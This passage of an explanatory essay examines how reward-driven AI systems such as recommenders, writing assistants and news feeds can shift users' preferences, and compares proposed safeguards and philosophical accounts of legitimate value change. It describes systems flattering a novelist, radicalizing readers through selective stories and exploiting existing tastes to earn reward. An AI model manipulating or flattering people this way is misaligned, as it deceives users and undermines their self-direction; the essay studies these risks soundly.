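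But a system without an incentive to change people can still change them. Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on simulated recommenders with ten types of user and ten types of article, where users grew more interested in whatever they saw. They treated users' preferences as delicate but let the system build loyalty by giving good service. Preferences still drifted, though less than under ordinary training, and accuracy was about the same. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more, because they showed people the same topics repeatedly.

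The method is therefore safe only if the delicate part is also *stable*, meaning that side effects are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable because they already withstand pressure from many directions. They also describe how this could fail if the stories that most interest a reader are the ones that would radicalize her. Rahman and colleagues' trial gives reason to doubt that values more generally are stable, since chatbots instructed not to recommend anything still shifted people's priorities for a while.

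The rule is also difficult to apply because, beyond a single step, experiments alone can't identify how much of an action's reward comes through the delicate part. Designers therefore need a simulator or further assumptions. Nor does the rule address tastes that already exist. It would remove the writing assistant's reason to teach a novelist to enjoy praise, but if he enjoyed praise from the start, the assistant would still earn its reward by flattering him.

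A cruder way to remove the incentive is to have the system plan only one step ahead, so that it can't plan to change someone for a later gain. But clickbait brings reward within that one step, and the system doesn't account for the trust lost later. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

### Scoring under correct beliefs

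If the trouble is deception, the designer can score each outcome as the person would if she knew the facts:

maximize the expected sum of R_θ(what actually happened), evaluated with correct beliefs

*Constructive Alignment* puts a related condition on the beliefs themselves. For every belief that shapes a person's preferences, the expected error must not grow from one step to the next:

expected error at t + 1 ≤ error at t

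The condition covers only factual errors, not moral disagreements, and it permits much useful influence. The paper cites its authors' earlier finding that mistaken folk theories shape what students want from their education, and that correcting those theories changes what they want. The flatterer fails the condition because the novelist comes to believe that weak drafts are good.

Selective truths are harder to detect. Suppose a city has forty true news stories a day, ten of them about crime, and the feed shows the reader only those ten. If she wrongly concludes that crime is rising, her error has grown, but the designer will notice only by measuring that particular belief. If she knows the crime figures, there is no error to correct, but the feed has still made crime more salient to her, as in Dietrich and List's account of preference change.

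The designer could ask what she would want if she had read all forty stories, and everything else that matters, with equal attention. Philosophers call this the ideal observer's standpoint. Carroll and colleagues note that Roderick Firth, who developed the idea, required the observer to be omniscient, so it is hard to collect feedback from one. As with the viewer of celebrity gossip, complete knowledge also might not settle the disagreement between her old and new selves.

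### Limits on influence, and asking people how they want to change

Another option is to allow influence but ration it. *Constructive Alignment* measures the distance Δ(t) between a person's expected preferences with the system and her expected preferences under a baseline policy, then sets two limits:

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B

Δ(t) ≤ δ at every step t

The baseline can be something other than inaction. For an AI tutor, the paper suggests comparing its influence with a human tutor's, so that ordinary educational influence uses up none of the allowance. This solves the tutor's problem, but only because the designer has already decided that a human tutor's influence is acceptable.

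As written, the second limit caps the distance from the baseline, although the paper presents it as a cap on the speed of change. A system could therefore use the whole of δ in a single step. The first limit penalizes good teaching, which is supposed to last, because it counts a lasting change again at every step. A shift of 0.5 that disappears after one step uses 0.5 of the budget, while a shift of 0.05 that lasts for twenty steps uses 1.

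Because the formula compares *expected* preferences, opposite shifts can also cancel. If a feed moves half its readers 0.5 to the left and the other half 0.5 to the right, and the model doesn't distinguish between them, the average stays the same and Δ is zero. A designer can avoid this by measuring the distance for each person before averaging. But even a perfect measure of distance leaves out direction, so a pupil who comes to love mathematics and a reader who comes to hate her neighbours could get the same score.

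A designer could ask people how they want to change instead of setting the limits alone. *Constructive Alignment* calls its limits meta-preferences, but the designer sets them, and only one depends on the person's own judgment. That limit requires the person's dissatisfaction with the whole interaction, judged by their preferences at the end, to stay below a threshold, and Bob's conversion would easily meet it.

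Asking beforehand avoids that problem, but a person's earlier and later wishes can conflict. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who for health reasons tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Both are sincere wishes about how to treat her preferences, and a designer still has to decide which one the assistant should follow. Requiring approval both before and after would rule out Bob's conversion, but it would also rule out algebra lessons for every child who didn't want them.

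### Philosophical views on changing selves

People also can't properly judge some experiences in advance. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some choices, such as having a child, both teach us what we couldn't have known before and change what we want. Someone who asks beforehand whether she will like the result lacks the relevant experience, and her preferences will have changed by the time the result arrives. Prior consent is therefore weaker evidence about the largest changes than about small ones.

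Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) treats such decisions as a problem of combining the values of past, present and future selves, and defends a weighted average. An average is more flexible than giving one self full control, but the answer depends heavily on the weights. In Bob's case over ten steps, leaving him alone beats converting him only if his original self has more than about 65% of the weight. Another problem arises when a system, instead of the person herself, weighs her future selves and can decide which one she will have. If future selves carry much weight, the system has a reason to create one that is easy to please.

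Nora Ammann, who writes about legitimate value change, looks at the process of change instead of comparing people's values before and after it. Her test is whether people can still direct how their own values develop. A good tutor leaves a pupil better able to question what she has learned, including the tutor's enthusiasm for it, whereas the flattered novelist loses his wish for the criticism that might correct him. The test gives a plausible reason for separating the two cases, but applying it requires a measure of self-direction. *Constructive Alignment* offers a rough substitute, which is to keep people's future options open when their preferences are uncertain. That would count against influences that isolate or mislead people, but also against commitments, such as marriage, that people value *because* they close off options.

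In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences are the wrong target for a general-purpose assistant. People construct their preferences from reasons and values, and these preferences vary with time and context. They think reward learning suits only narrow tasks in which people are willing to weigh their values on one scale. For other tasks, they argue that an AI system should meet the standards for its role, and that everyone with a stake in the system should have a say in setting those standards.

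This approach helps distinguish the cases of Bob and Diana, whose numbers are identical. We expect a trainer to push a client who has signed up for training, but we don't expect an assistant to recruit its user to a conspiracy theory, regardless of either person's reward function. The approach helps less with the news feed, because people disagree about what standards a feed should meet. It also doesn't remove the need for measurement, since a standard that forbids flattery is of little use without a way to detect it.

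### The tutor, the flatterer and the news feed

The table's entries depend on the assumptions that the pupil would not have come to enjoy algebra on her own, that the novelist wanted honest criticism at first, and that the reader has no false beliefs.

| Rule | Tutor | Flatterer | News feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score by the initial reward | Allows lessons only if the pupil valued their results at the start | Blocks flattery, because he wanted criticism | Keeps serving her old interest in schools, even if she has good reasons to change |
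| Score by the no-influence baseline | Gives no credit for her new enjoyment | Blocks flattery if he would still have wanted criticism | Gives no credit for her new interest in crime |
| Forbid departures from the baseline | Forbids the change | Forbids the change | Forbids the change |
| Require every possible self to prefer the result to inaction | Blocks lessons if any possible pupil would object | Blocks flattery if his critical self would rather have no assistant | Blocks the feed if her earlier self would rather have none |
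| Learn only a reward the system can't influence | Ignores her new enjoyment | Ignores his new taste for praise | Ignores her new interest in crime |
| Remove the incentive that runs through preferences | Gives no reason to make algebra enjoyable, though it may become so | Gives no reason to create a taste for praise, but lets the assistant exploit an existing one | Gives no reason to change her interests, but doesn't prevent it |
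| Score under correct beliefs | Allows the change | Blocks false praise, but may miss selective praise | Allows the change |
| Limit the amount of influence | Allows as much as a human tutor would have, if that is the baseline | Allows a little flattery | Allows small shifts, and large ones that cancel out across readers |
| Ask the person | May block lessons if asked before, allows them if asked after | Blocks flattery if asked before, allows it if asked after | Depends on when she is asked |
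| Apply the standards of the role | Allows the change | Blocks flattery | Depends on what people agree a news feed should do |
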